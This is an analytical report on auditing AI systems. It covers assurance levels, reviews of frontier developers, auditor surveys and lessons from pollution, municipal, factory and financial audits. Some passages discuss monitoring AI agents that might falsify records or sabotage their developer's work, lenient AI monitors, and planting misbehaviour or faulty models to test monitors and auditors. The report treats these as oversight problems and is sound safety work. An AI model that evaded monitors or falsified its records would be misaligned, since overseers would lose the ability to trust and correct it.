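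| 2 | More non-public information, and less of the company's word | Risks across the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions than at level 2 | The full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet |
| 4 | Enough evidence to test the company's honesty | All of this, with significant deception ruled out | Not yet |

The audit levels differ most in what a reader must still take on trust. After a level 1 audit, the reader has to assume that the company described its system honestly and that no serious risk lies outside that system. At level 2, auditors can check more of the company's statements, but a determined company could still deceive them. Only level 4 rules out deception large enough to matter.

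Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have more access at higher levels of assurance. An auditor might need access to model internals, training processes, the use of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. Higher levels will also take more time. Three people spent six days examining one week of events at OpenAI, and each test of a monitoring system took three weeks. An examination of a whole company would surely take months. To rule out deception, an auditor would probably have to keep checking indefinitely, because a company can behave well for the length of any visit.

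By this scale, METR's October review reaches level 1 at most, since it relies on a single document that the company wrote. The investigation at OpenAI is harder to classify because the investigators saw raw records, which is more than level 1 requires, but only for one incident and mostly for one week. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has roughly the kind of access that level 2 requires, but the November assessment covered only one category of risk, so it was not yet a level 2 audit of the company.

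(Brundage and colleagues include staff of METR and of other organisations that assess AI companies, which stand to gain if demand for such work grows. But they rate current practice at the bottom of their own scale, which is hardly flattering to those organisations.)

### Why developers limit outside work

Developers describe the purpose of outside work more modestly. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives outside assessors three possible jobs. They can confirm a company's findings by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the model with their own methods, or contribute expertise the company lacks, for example in biology. The Forum says this work can complement a company's own safety processes but not replace them, and it leaves the timing and depth of assessments to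 the developer.

The Forum is cautious because few organisations can do the work rigorously and securely, and because there are no technical standards, which makes different assessors' results hard to compare. It adds that repeating a company's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and can be impossible without revealing commercial secrets or techniques that would help somebody misuse the model. It therefore recommends that assessors get only the minimum information they need, and that companies protect their training data and model weights.

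The worry about security is well founded. METR reported two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an obvious target. Having assessors work on a developer's premises and computers, as METR now does at Anthropic, solves much of this problem.

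The shortage of assessors is a weaker reason, because developers partly control it. An organisation can hardly gain experience examining frontier developers if few of them give it access. Money also seems to be less of an obstacle than it was, at least for METR, which secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

The rule of minimum information is the most doubtful part of the Forum's position, because someone has to decide what the minimum is and the company has an interest in setting it low. The October review shows the danger, since the examples Anthropic left out of its public report were the ones that lowered the reviewers' opinion of its monitoring. The Forum itself warns that documents describe how safeguards are meant to work, which may differ from how they work in practice, and that reviewers who run no tests are less likely to find new ways around the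 safeguards.

The Forum's strongest argument is that the effort put into a review should match the risk. The Forum suggests that checking a few of the company's results may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while a model near or past one may also need independent tests. This is sensible as long as someone other than the developer can judge how near the threshold is. METR's doubt about whether Anthropic's July models had already crossed a threshold suggests that this judgement itself needs review.

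### Yearly audits of models that last for months

Even a thorough review can arrive too late to be very useful. Anthropic's August report covered the company's models as of July 15. METR published its review of the misalignment section 14 weeks after that date and its review of the automated research section 16 weeks after it. By then, METR had already published its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, so the conclusion that the older models were not capable enough to be dangerous was of limited help in assessing the new one.

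Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, but at this pace a yearly audit that focused on models would soon be out of date. Suppose a company replaces its main model every four months, and the auditor starts on the day of a release and takes three months. The report would come out one month before the next release, so it would describe the current model for only one month of the year. Auditing every release would raise this to three months. Cutting each audit to two weeks would raise it to more than ten months, but two weeks is probably too short for anything deeper than level 1.

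Some of what an auditor examines, such as a company's rules for stopping a release or its staff's willingness to report problems, may stay much the same through several models. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose combining periodic deep assessments of these matters, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes from day to day. Auditors would state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions no longer held. For example, METR's October conclusion might have been valid only for models no more capable than the ones it covered, and would have lapsed if a model scored above an agreed level on a test.

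For that to work, the auditor has to hear about every important change, including changes to models the public never sees. Anthropic's August report covered an internal model it had no plans to release, and the main model in the Hugging Face incident was also internal. An audit schedule tied to public releases would have missed both.

Continuous monitoring also needs records that the monitored AI agents cannot falsify, which OpenAI did not have in July, and a way to read those records. Analysing one week of the Hugging Face incident cost about $400,000 in AI model use, and a full year at that rate would cost about $21 million. Routine checks could be much cheaper because they would not have to reconstruct every agent's motives, but the number of agents to monitor is likely to grow.

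People cannot read records on this scale, so other AI models will have to do most of the reading. Auditors could reduce the risk that the reading model is too lenient by using a model from a different company than the one under review. They could also mix transcripts of known misbehaviour with the real ones and count how many of the planted ones it flags, much as researchers plant faults to test auditors. Without such a check, months without a report could mean either that the agents behaved well or that the monitor let misbehaviour pass.

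## What auditors say about access, tools, cost and skills

Few auditors have METR's money or its desks at Anthropic, and those who audit hiring tools, chatbots and other ordinary products work with much less. Most of what is known about their difficulties comes from surveys and interviews. These can identify obstacles but can't reliably measure how common each one is, because there is no complete list of AI auditors from which to draw a random sample.

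### Auditors in 2022

Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022) published the first broad survey in *Who Audits the Auditors?* They listed 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to AI auditing, interviewed leading figures at about ten of the organisations, and sent a survey to contacts at all 189. Of the 152 people who answered, 56 had taken part in an audit. The others included researchers, campaigners and a few regulators.

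About 78% of the auditors checked a system's accuracy or fairness, and as many checked its training data, but only 52% checked whether people could report harm or appeal against a decision. Just 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools. Reid Blackman, who runs an auditing company, explained that ready-made fairness software isn't enough on its own, because a system can't meet every mathematical definition of fairness at once and somebody has to choose the right one for each use.

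Of 43 auditors whom the researchers asked for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied any documentation and four linked to results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements with clients, although 82% favoured publishing at least something. When the survey asked who the best auditors in the field were, everyone named by more than one respondent had published an audit. Costanza-Chock and colleagues take this as a sign that publishing increases trust. That goes a bit far, because people are unlikely to nominate an auditor whose work they have never seen.

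The most common unmet need among auditors was a commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time, reported by 28 of the 43 who answered (65%). Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Eighty percent of auditors had at least once recommended changes that the company did not make.

Access depended heavily on who employed the auditor. None of the auditors who worked inside the company they audited lacked the data or technical access they needed. But 58% of contractors did, even though companies were paying them for the audits, and so did 50% of independent auditors. These groups had at most 12, 16 and 11 members respectively, which is too few for the difference between 58% and 50% to be meaningful.

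Of all respondents, 95% wanted the law to require audits, though most of these wanted it only for high-stakes systems. Respondents split almost evenly on whether the law should also define an audit. Liz O'Sullivan, then head of the auditing company Parity, worried that a legal requirement would attract dishonest firms. Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA, which audited HireVue, worried that a legal definition would be too narrow. New York's later rules lend some support to O'Neil's concern, since they define a bias audit but leave out age and disability.

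Auditors stand to gain from laws that make companies hire them, and the survey's other respondents already worked on or close to audits, so their support for mandates is weak evidence that mandates work. Respondents were much less keen on formal accreditation of auditors, which ranked among the three lowest of 13 proposals. Self-interest might partly explain this too, although most respondents were not auditors. Auditors' answers about how rarely they publish their work or follow a standard are more credible, because they don't reflect well on auditors.

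### Plenty of tools for measuring, few for anything else

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues collected 390 audit tools between August 2022 and September 2023, counting guides and checklists as well as software. They also interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, mostly in North America, whom they found through their own contacts and referrals. The table gives the number of tools for each stage of an audit. Some tools serve more than one stage.

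| Stage | Tools | What they help auditors do |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering harms | 43 | Find systems worth auditing and collect reports of harm |
| Setting standards | 184 | Decide what to check, using principles, checklists and documentation |
| Access through the company | 12 | Query a model or its data through an interface that the company controls |
| Collecting data from outside | 42 | Gather results from web pages, volunteers or test accounts |
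| Analysing performance | 116 | Measure accuracy and fairness, or explain a model's outputs |
| Communicating results | 2 | Present data to a wider audience |
| Advocacy | 13 | Organise campaigns and find legal precedents |

The large number for standards overstates how much practical guidance auditors have. It includes 75 statements of principle, and auditors who wanted to know what to measure found many of these resources too vague. One interviewee from a campaign group complained that guidance mostly covered fairness.

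Auditors also spent much of their time on work for which Ojewale and colleagues found no specialised tools. A government auditor said that "90% of the work is figuring out what different tables are" and how to join them. A journalist described writing programs to collect data from websites and constantly repairing them as the sites changed. These problems are common in work with messy data, and more money or better software can fix them.

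Interviewees disagreed about inside access. Several wanted companies to supply data directly, but the journalist called inside access "a trap" because the company decides what the auditor sees. One auditor said companies usually let in only people willing to say nice things about the technology. For-profit companies built three-quarters of the tools that offer access through the company.

Auditors who work from outside a company risk losing access and facing legal action. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data from volunteers. Facebook first suggested that a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission required this, but backtracked after the commission called the claim inaccurate. American auditors also worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers. One federal court had ruled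 that the law does not cover research into algorithmic discrimination, but a journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that courts were divided and that the law was still a threat to the work.

### How many people do this work now

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that 524 companies in Britain sell AI assurance, employ about 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Assurance is broader than auditing and covers any service or product that helps to measure or demonstrate whether an AI system is trustworthy. Earlier government market research found that only 84 of the 524 companies specialised in AI assurance, and the roadmap describes independent assurers as a relatively small part of the market. The number of people in Britain who audit other companies' AI systems must therefore be well below 12,500, but the roadmap gives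 no separate figure.

Buyers have trouble telling which of these companies are good. The roadmap calls the quality of British services unclear, and cites research suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Companies in Singapore also hear that they should test their systems but don't know who is qualified to do it, according to Md Nur in *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them*. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) quotes the scheme's organisers, who say technical testing services "remain in short supply".

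People with the right combination of skills seem to be scarce. Research by the UK government and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that every kind of auditor needs to understand risks, regulation and the industry the system operates in. Those who test systems also need deep technical knowledge, while those who examine a company's management need more skill in leadership and strategy. Assurance companies mostly train their own staff, because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. "There's no university course for this," one practitioner said in *Where will AI assurance skills come from?*, an article from the English accountancy body ICAEW.

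Britain has only begun to build an AI assurance profession. A consortium launched in June 2026 has a year to write a voluntary code of ethics, list the skills that different jobs require and work out what information assurers need from clients, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). Any professional certificate would come after that.

Training more auditors would not help much if few companies wanted audits. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and campaign groups, finds in *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* that demand for independent assurance is low and depends on regulation, legal liability or market expectations. Its *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust?* reports that monitoring after release is the least requested service, which is unfortunate because a system can change soon after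 an audit. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* reports that its interviewees also thought demand was below its potential. They said that supply lagged behind possible demand, by which they meant what companies might buy in a better-developed market.

Assurance companies told the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, that regulation should do more to create demand for their services. They have a commercial interest in saying so, but their view fits what happened in New York, where few employers published an audit even when the law required them to.

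Almost all of this evidence comes from rich countries. Costanza-Chock and colleagues received one response each from Africa, Asia and South America. Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) argues that developing countries face distinct challenges and need investment in infrastructure and skills, and partnerships to pool resources.

### What an outside test takes

The most useful figures on effort come from Singapore. The AI Verify Foundation (2025), a subsidiary of a government agency, reported on a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, an airport chatbot and software for screening job candidates. About half of the organisations and testers were based in Singapore.

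Many of the tests took the tester and client a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. A few took hundreds of hours. The foundation does not give prices, but at an assumed $200 an hour, 50 to 100 hours would cost $10,000 to $20,000. That would be a minor expense for a bank but might be a significant one for a charity or a small start-up. Computing costs were apparently small.

The pilot covered only technical testing, not compliance, so these were evaluations rather than full audits. The clients had all volunteered, and they chose which risks mattered most. An audit of an unwilling company against a legal standard would surely take longer. The foundation did not ask to see the results, so the pilot cannot show whether 50 hours were enough to find serious faults.

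Most testers used a few hundred test cases. If 300 random cases produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be 1%, by the same arithmetic as for the medical chatbot. A 99.99% chance of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time requires about 92,000 random prompts. In a guest article in the foundation's report, the co-founder of one testing firm mistakenly puts the figure at about 10,000, which would give only a 63% chance of producing even one such failure.

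Much of the work went into deciding what to test. A standard score for summaries may give every fact equal weight, but a summary of a colonoscopy report that gets the number of polyps wrong could be worthless even if the rest is good. Testers need a doctor to point that out. The firm testing the hospital's tool added two checks to the usual comparison of summaries. It compared the extracted facts with a human expert's version, and it worked out what the standard medical guideline would recommend based on those facts.

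Auditors in the 2022 survey ranked cost and companies' reluctance to agree to an audit as their two biggest barriers. Judging by the Singapore figures, the price of a basic test seems unlikely to deter a large company. O'Neil pointed to the expense of making algorithms fairer, which cheaper audits would not reduce. She told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that companies exist to make money and that it is "expensive to put constraints of fairness onto their algorithms".

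### What clients refuse to share

British assurers told the government that clients often withhold information about training data, models and how the company manages them. Some clients fear losing commercial secrets. Others put delivering the product first, don't realise that their systems pose a risk, or never kept the relevant records. In Singapore, confidentiality and privacy rules sometimes stopped testers from accessing the data, the client's instructions to the model, or even the application itself.

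The right remedy depends on the reason for the refusal. A client that fears leaks may accept an audit inside a secure computing environment, like the one the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried. A client that does not know what to share may only need guidelines. Neither remedy would persuade a company whose lawyers prefer not to know. Several of Costanza-Chock and colleagues' interviewees had also met this problem.

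*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI within larger systems, found that nearly 75% of the audits it covered used an internal approach, and only a quarter discussed any involvement by the vendor. The review suggests that insiders do the work because they are the ones with access. It argues that trade secrets don't make outside access impossible, since auditors of ordinary IT systems routinely see everything they need.

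### Which obstacles need a law

The table groups the main obstacles by what would remove them. Figures out of 17 refer to tests in Singapore, and figures out of 43 refer to auditors in the 2022 survey.

| Obstacle | How many reported it | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or creating realistic test data | 13 of 17 | Money and experts' time |
| Getting time from the client's experts | 4 of 17 | Money, if the client plans for it |
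| No detailed record of steps inside the application | 4 of 17 | Better software, or a legal duty to keep records |
| Confidentiality, privacy or security limits | 5 of 17 | Secure facilities in some cases, legal powers in others |
| No access to the system's outputs or decisions | 17 of 43 | Legal powers, if the company refuses |
| No ability to publish a report | 16 of 43 | A legal right to publish, or better contracts |
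| No commitment to fix what the audit finds | 28 of 43 | A regulator or court, or public pressure |

In the Singapore pilot, where the clients wanted the tests, the most common obstacle was practical. Respondents to the 2022 survey, who included auditors whom companies had not invited, most often complained of a lack of power. The two groups answered different questions, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the pattern makes sense because money and training help auditors whose clients cooperate.

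Before signing a contract, an auditor could insist on the right to publish, but the company can then hire somebody less demanding. A law that applied to every auditor would prevent that if it were enforced. The review of AI within larger systems notes that EU data protection law already gives people rights of access to information, but that weak enforcement makes these rights hard to use.

More data, computing power or queries can sometimes make up for missing access. Goyal and colleagues describe an "exchange rate" between access, data and computing power, and suggest that a company unwilling to open up its model could offer more queries instead. For detecting lies by language models, access to one layer of the model's internal signals gave most of the benefit, so a company could share that layer and keep the rest private. But an auditor who suspects the company of falsifying its answers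 still needs the missing access. Goyal and colleagues ran their fairness and manipulation experiments on small models they had trained themselves, so the exchange rates for a commercial product may be quite different.

### Whether AI makes audits cheap enough

AI tools already do a large share of the testing. Most of the testers in Singapore used a language model to grade the application's answers, because human experts could not read enough of them. Others used AI to write test questions, including thousands of attempts to make the airport chatbot misbehave. Using AI in these ways directly addresses the most common practical obstacle, and models have improved a great deal since that pilot.

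The savings are smaller for an audit as a whole. Suppose the auditor and client spend 50 hours deciding what to test and how, and 30 hours running the tests and reading the results. If AI cuts the 30 hours to three, the whole audit drops from 80 hours to 53, a saving of about a third. AI can help with the first 50 hours too, but somebody at the hospital still has to say which mistakes would endanger a patient.

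A more important gain may be thoroughness. With AI writing and grading the questions, an auditor could run 30,000 tests instead of 300. Finding no failures would then lower the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to 0.01%, assuming the grader missed none. A grader that wrongly flagged 0.5% of good answers would also leave about 150 false alarms for a person to check. Because graders can make such mistakes, the testers in Singapore generally compared the AI's grades with human ones. In the same report, a partner at the accounting firm PwC warned that a grader from the same family as the tested model might be biased.

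AI could also ease the shortage of skilled people, but the evidence is limited. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* found that AI help raised auditors' average success rate, though all 71 auditors were students from one university course, and 40 were undergraduates. The experiment therefore shows that AI can make beginners more productive at breaking a system. It provides little evidence about experienced auditors, or about the judgement that British employers say they can't find.

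Independent auditors who work from outside may gain the most from AI agents, since they need no client's permission and spend much of their time collecting and cleaning data. An agent can probably write and repair the programs that one journalist kept having to fix. The journalist also complained about "how much lawyering I need to even get one tool off the ground", and wanted an exemption from the computer fraud law more than any new access from platforms.

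## What other industries show about who pays and who checks the auditor

An AI auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient with the client. Auditors of factories, company accounts and town budgets have faced the same conflict for much longer, and researchers have measured how it affects their reports. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a regulator let economists change who chose, paid and checked the auditors of polluting plants.

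### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to commission an audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. On paper, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to audit.

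But the plant chose and paid the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the results were unreliable.

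The trial ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to the audit rule. The researchers left 240 plants, chosen at random, under the old rules and put the other 233 under new ones. These required each plant to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how closely the original readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

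Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old rules, and the results showed how poorly the usual system worked. For particulates (dust and droplets in the gas from boilers), auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors reported 73% of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. An auditor inventing readings would have reason to choose numbers in that range, because they pass without looking too good.

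Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to about 5%. Some misreporting continued, since auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these same firms reported more violations under the new rules. A tendency for more honest firms to take the better-paid work therefore doesn't explain the result.

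### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation describes how widely readings vary). Almost all the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

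These two results are consistent because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and many of them were still over the limit afterwards. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for a reading slightly over the limit, but it took one of these steps for more than 70% of readings over ten times the limit. It was therefore mainly the worst polluters who risked severe penalties from an honest report.

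The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and capping those readings shrinks the difference to 0.11–0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because these plants had long records of violations and other samples from the same sites were also very dirty.

They estimate, very tentatively, that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the engineers doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

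### Why the parts of the reform are hard to separate

Plants under the new rules got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. There were too few plants to test each part alone. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some parts would work alone. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take a higher fee and keep inventing them. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even when somebody checks a few readings. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory costs still has a reason to skip the samples.

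Two findings give some evidence about the separate parts, though both are weaker than the main result. Reported pollution under the new rules fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began at the start of the second. Reports under the old rules did not jump. This suggests that accuracy pay mattered, unless something else changed for the same plants at the same time. At the end of the trial, the colleges visited plants under the old rules for the first time. Auditors who had just had a client back-checked became more accurate at plants where they had previously expected no checks.

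### Random auditors for Italian towns

Italy made a similar change to the auditors of town budgets, but without back-checks or accuracy pay. A 2011 reform replaced the mayor's choice of auditor with a random draw, which took effect in each town when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) isolates the effect by comparing towns that had already had the draw with towns still waiting for it. The comparison is reasonable because the terms ended at different times for historical reasons that mayors could not influence.

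The draw cut the share of auditors who lived in the town they audited from 31% to under 1%, and the share who had the same surname as a local politician from 7% to 1%. Towns with a randomly drawn auditor increased their net budget surplus by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. They did this mostly by collecting more property tax, apparently from buildings they had previously left untaxed, and not by cutting spending. Towns that had not yet switched also improved if they were near one that had, by about 60% as much, perhaps because their mayors expected the change.

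The effects were larger where the risk of a captured auditor had been highest, and where the auditor had more expertise. Vannutelli reads the second result as a possible trade-off between independence and knowledge, because a mayor who chooses the auditor may pick a friend but may also pick someone who understands the town.

Some of the people the reform constrained disliked it, and in 2019 large towns won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

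### What makes factory auditors report more violations

Clothing and electronics brands pay auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers, but these audits can fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected labour standard. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The average audit reported 6.5 violations. The table shows how that number varied with the auditors and with who paid for the audit, other things being equal.

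| Feature of the audit | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Somebody on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team was all women, compared with all men | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, compared with all men | 7% more |
| The best-trained member had taken seven more training courses | About one more violation |

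Neither graduate degrees nor unannounced visits made a clear difference. Experience helped, but less as auditors gained more of it. Auditors told the researchers that factory workers, who are mostly women, talk more openly to female auditors.

Nobody assigned these features at random, so Short and colleagues compare each factory with itself at different times, which removes fixed differences between factories from the comparison. The auditing company told them it chose teams by language and availability, which makes it unlikely that tougher auditors systematically went to worse factories.

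The case is weaker for payment, which was only a control variable in the study. Brands nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that they did not base this on a factory's record. But a brand might pass the cost to a supplier once it trusted the supplier more, and audits paid for by suppliers would then find fewer violations because the factories had improved. The study also has no back-checks, so it can show that some auditors report more violations, which is probably better, but not that they report more accurately.

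An 8% difference looks small next to the results from Gujarat. The two figures measure different things, but a real difference is also likely, because factories that paid had usually not decided to have the audit. They also all dealt with the same auditing company, so they had less chance to shop around for a lenient one. Human Rights Watch reports more direct pressure elsewhere, with some auditors who were appointed and paid by suppliers describing requests to delete findings or to report serious ones only orally.

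### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Financial auditing offers evidence on a different remedy, in which companies still hire their own auditors but a public body inspects those auditors. The American energy company Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion before it collapsed. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned consulting fees from it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that many people blame the reckless accounting partly on these fees and on Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client.

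In 2002, Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). A congressional report had recommended a similar body in the 1970s, after an earlier bankruptcy, but the profession resisted. *In the Arena*, a speech by a PCAOB board member, describes how the PCAOB works. Only two of its five board members may be certified accountants, and most of its money comes from a fee on listed companies and brokers. Its inspectors pick some audits at random and others because they look risky, then read the auditor's working papers, the records of what the auditor did and why. In 2024 they inspected 171 firms and reviewed parts of 803 audits. The PCAOB reports publicly on each firm but keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

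It is hard to tell whether the inspections improved audits, because the law applied to every American listed company and left no obvious comparison group. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* uses a partial substitute, foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whose governments forbid the PCAOB to inspect local auditors. It finds that auditors the PCAOB may inspect do better work. But countries that keep inspectors out may also differ in other ways, such as how strictly they enforce their own accounting rules.

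Defond and Lennox, in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, follow American audit firms over time. They study audits of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. When inspectors found more faults than before in a firm's audits of these controls, the firm then told more of its clients that their controls were inadequate. The firms also gave more of these negative opinions to clients whose accounts really were wrong, which suggests that they were not merely being defensive. Defond and Lennox acknowledge that most earlier research had found little evidence of better American audits, and that the profession calls the inspections largely ineffective.

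Later reviews are more favourable. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* concludes that most of the evidence now points to an improvement, but warns that inspectors who hope for a job in the industry may be lenient with it. *The Effect of National Inspection Regimes on Audit Quality* (2017) compares countries before and after they set up such bodies and finds that audits improved, mainly in the countries that committed to public oversight early.

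I find this evidence moderately convincing. It is less direct than the evidence from Gujarat, because these studies rely on indirect signs of quality and nobody repeats the whole audit to see what the first auditor missed. In the speech, the board member says that audit quality has "improved dramatically" and credits inspections with much of the improvement, but also calls for a definition of audit quality.

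### The choices in designing an audit system

Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in finance, health, transport and other fields, and found that "audit" covers very different arrangements. They argue that a third-party audit may be no better than an internal one if the auditee picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and controls access, and little happens afterwards. The table sets out the main choices, with evidence from their survey and the studies above.

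| Choice | What favours the auditee | Alternative | Evidence for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The auditee picks the auditor | A regulator assigns one | Strong, from Gujarat and Italy |
| Payment | The auditee pays, and may also buy consulting | A fixed fee from a central pool | Good, though seldom separate from selection |
| Access | The auditee decides what the auditor sees | A legal right to enter and see records | Mostly indirect |
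| Disclosure | The report stays private | A public summary or register | Mixed |
| Liability | The auditee can threaten to sue | Protection for honest work, and loss of accreditation for serious misconduct | Little direct evidence |
| Supervision | Nobody checks the auditor | Back-checks, or inspection of working papers | Strong as part of the Gujarat reform, moderate for inspections |

Car owners who can choose where to have their emissions tested tend to avoid garages that fail cars, and garages with more to sell them are more likely to pass a car that should fail. Patients at 205 English hospitals rated the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods, which suggests that hospitals clean more when inspectors are there.

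Disclosure has a less consistent record. One study found that publishing food-safety results made businesses comply more, but others found no benefit, and some restaurant grading schemes had inflated grades. Food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, so a published grade may depend as much on the inspector as on the kitchen. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made such inspections more consistent.

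It is harder to decide how long an auditor should stay with one client. Factory auditors reported slightly less on a return visit, but a new auditor has to learn the client's systems from the beginning. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where those systems are hard to learn, as a large AI developer's surely would be.

Raji and colleagues recommend a national board to accredit and supervise AI auditors. They prefer accreditation to government licences because licences tend to reduce the supply of services and the evidence that they raise quality is mixed. They also recommend that either a regulator choose the auditor or a central fund pay for the work. Under the EU's rules for online platforms, companies choose and pay their own auditors.

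### When public bodies do the auditing

A government can also employ the auditors itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, mostly in the United States. It splits each audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging that evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks only the auditors.

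Public bodies tend to do more of the checking where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks are poorly understood, where checks are expensive and where the information is sensitive. They also do more in industries with only a few large companies, since a small staff can cover those but not thousands of different radio devices.

Stein and colleagues conclude that governments should take part directly in the most dangerous tests of advanced AI, especially those that need access to a model's internals. They would leave simpler black-box tests and reviews of company management and security to private auditors under public supervision. They think this could require hundreds of government staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU.

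Their argument is sensible, but it only describes how governments divide the work. They assume an arrangement works when the auditor's strengths match the industry's needs, and they do not measure whether the audits found more faults. Nine cases are also too few to separate the effect of danger from that of politics or history.

### Whether the lessons carry over to AI

Pollution is measured in an agreed unit against a legal limit, such as 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre of gas, and a second team can measure the same chimney again ten days later. Some AI audits can be checked in a similar way. A second assessor with an employer's full records can recalculate an impact ratio, and would soon catch an auditor who had used only the rows that favoured the employer. Anyone with a sample of the advertisements that users saw can check whether a platform's public record includes them.

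No such unit exists for the risk that an AI model will sabotage its developer's work, or that a platform will distort an election. Two competent assessors can disagree in good faith about either risk, so a mismatch would not show that the first was careless or corrupt. Paying auditors to match the second assessor could even do harm. If an auditor searches for weeks and finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one unusual kind of conversation, and the second assessor's shorter search misses it, the formula from Gujarat would cut the auditor's pay for a correct finding.

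A back-check can still work for faults that the auditor reports. If the auditor keeps the prompts and the developer keeps that version of the model, a second assessor can repeat the steps and see whether the fault appears. Clean reports are harder to check, because the second assessor may miss the same fault the auditor missed. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever relies on the auditor secretly changes something to see whether the auditor reports it. For AI, a regulator could secretly include a model with a planted fault, as researchers do in auditing games. This would need the developer's help, and the auditor might guess which model had the planted fault. Where neither method is practical, inspectors could read the auditor's working papers, as the PCAOB does, and judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, though this would catch laziness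 more reliably than honest mistakes.

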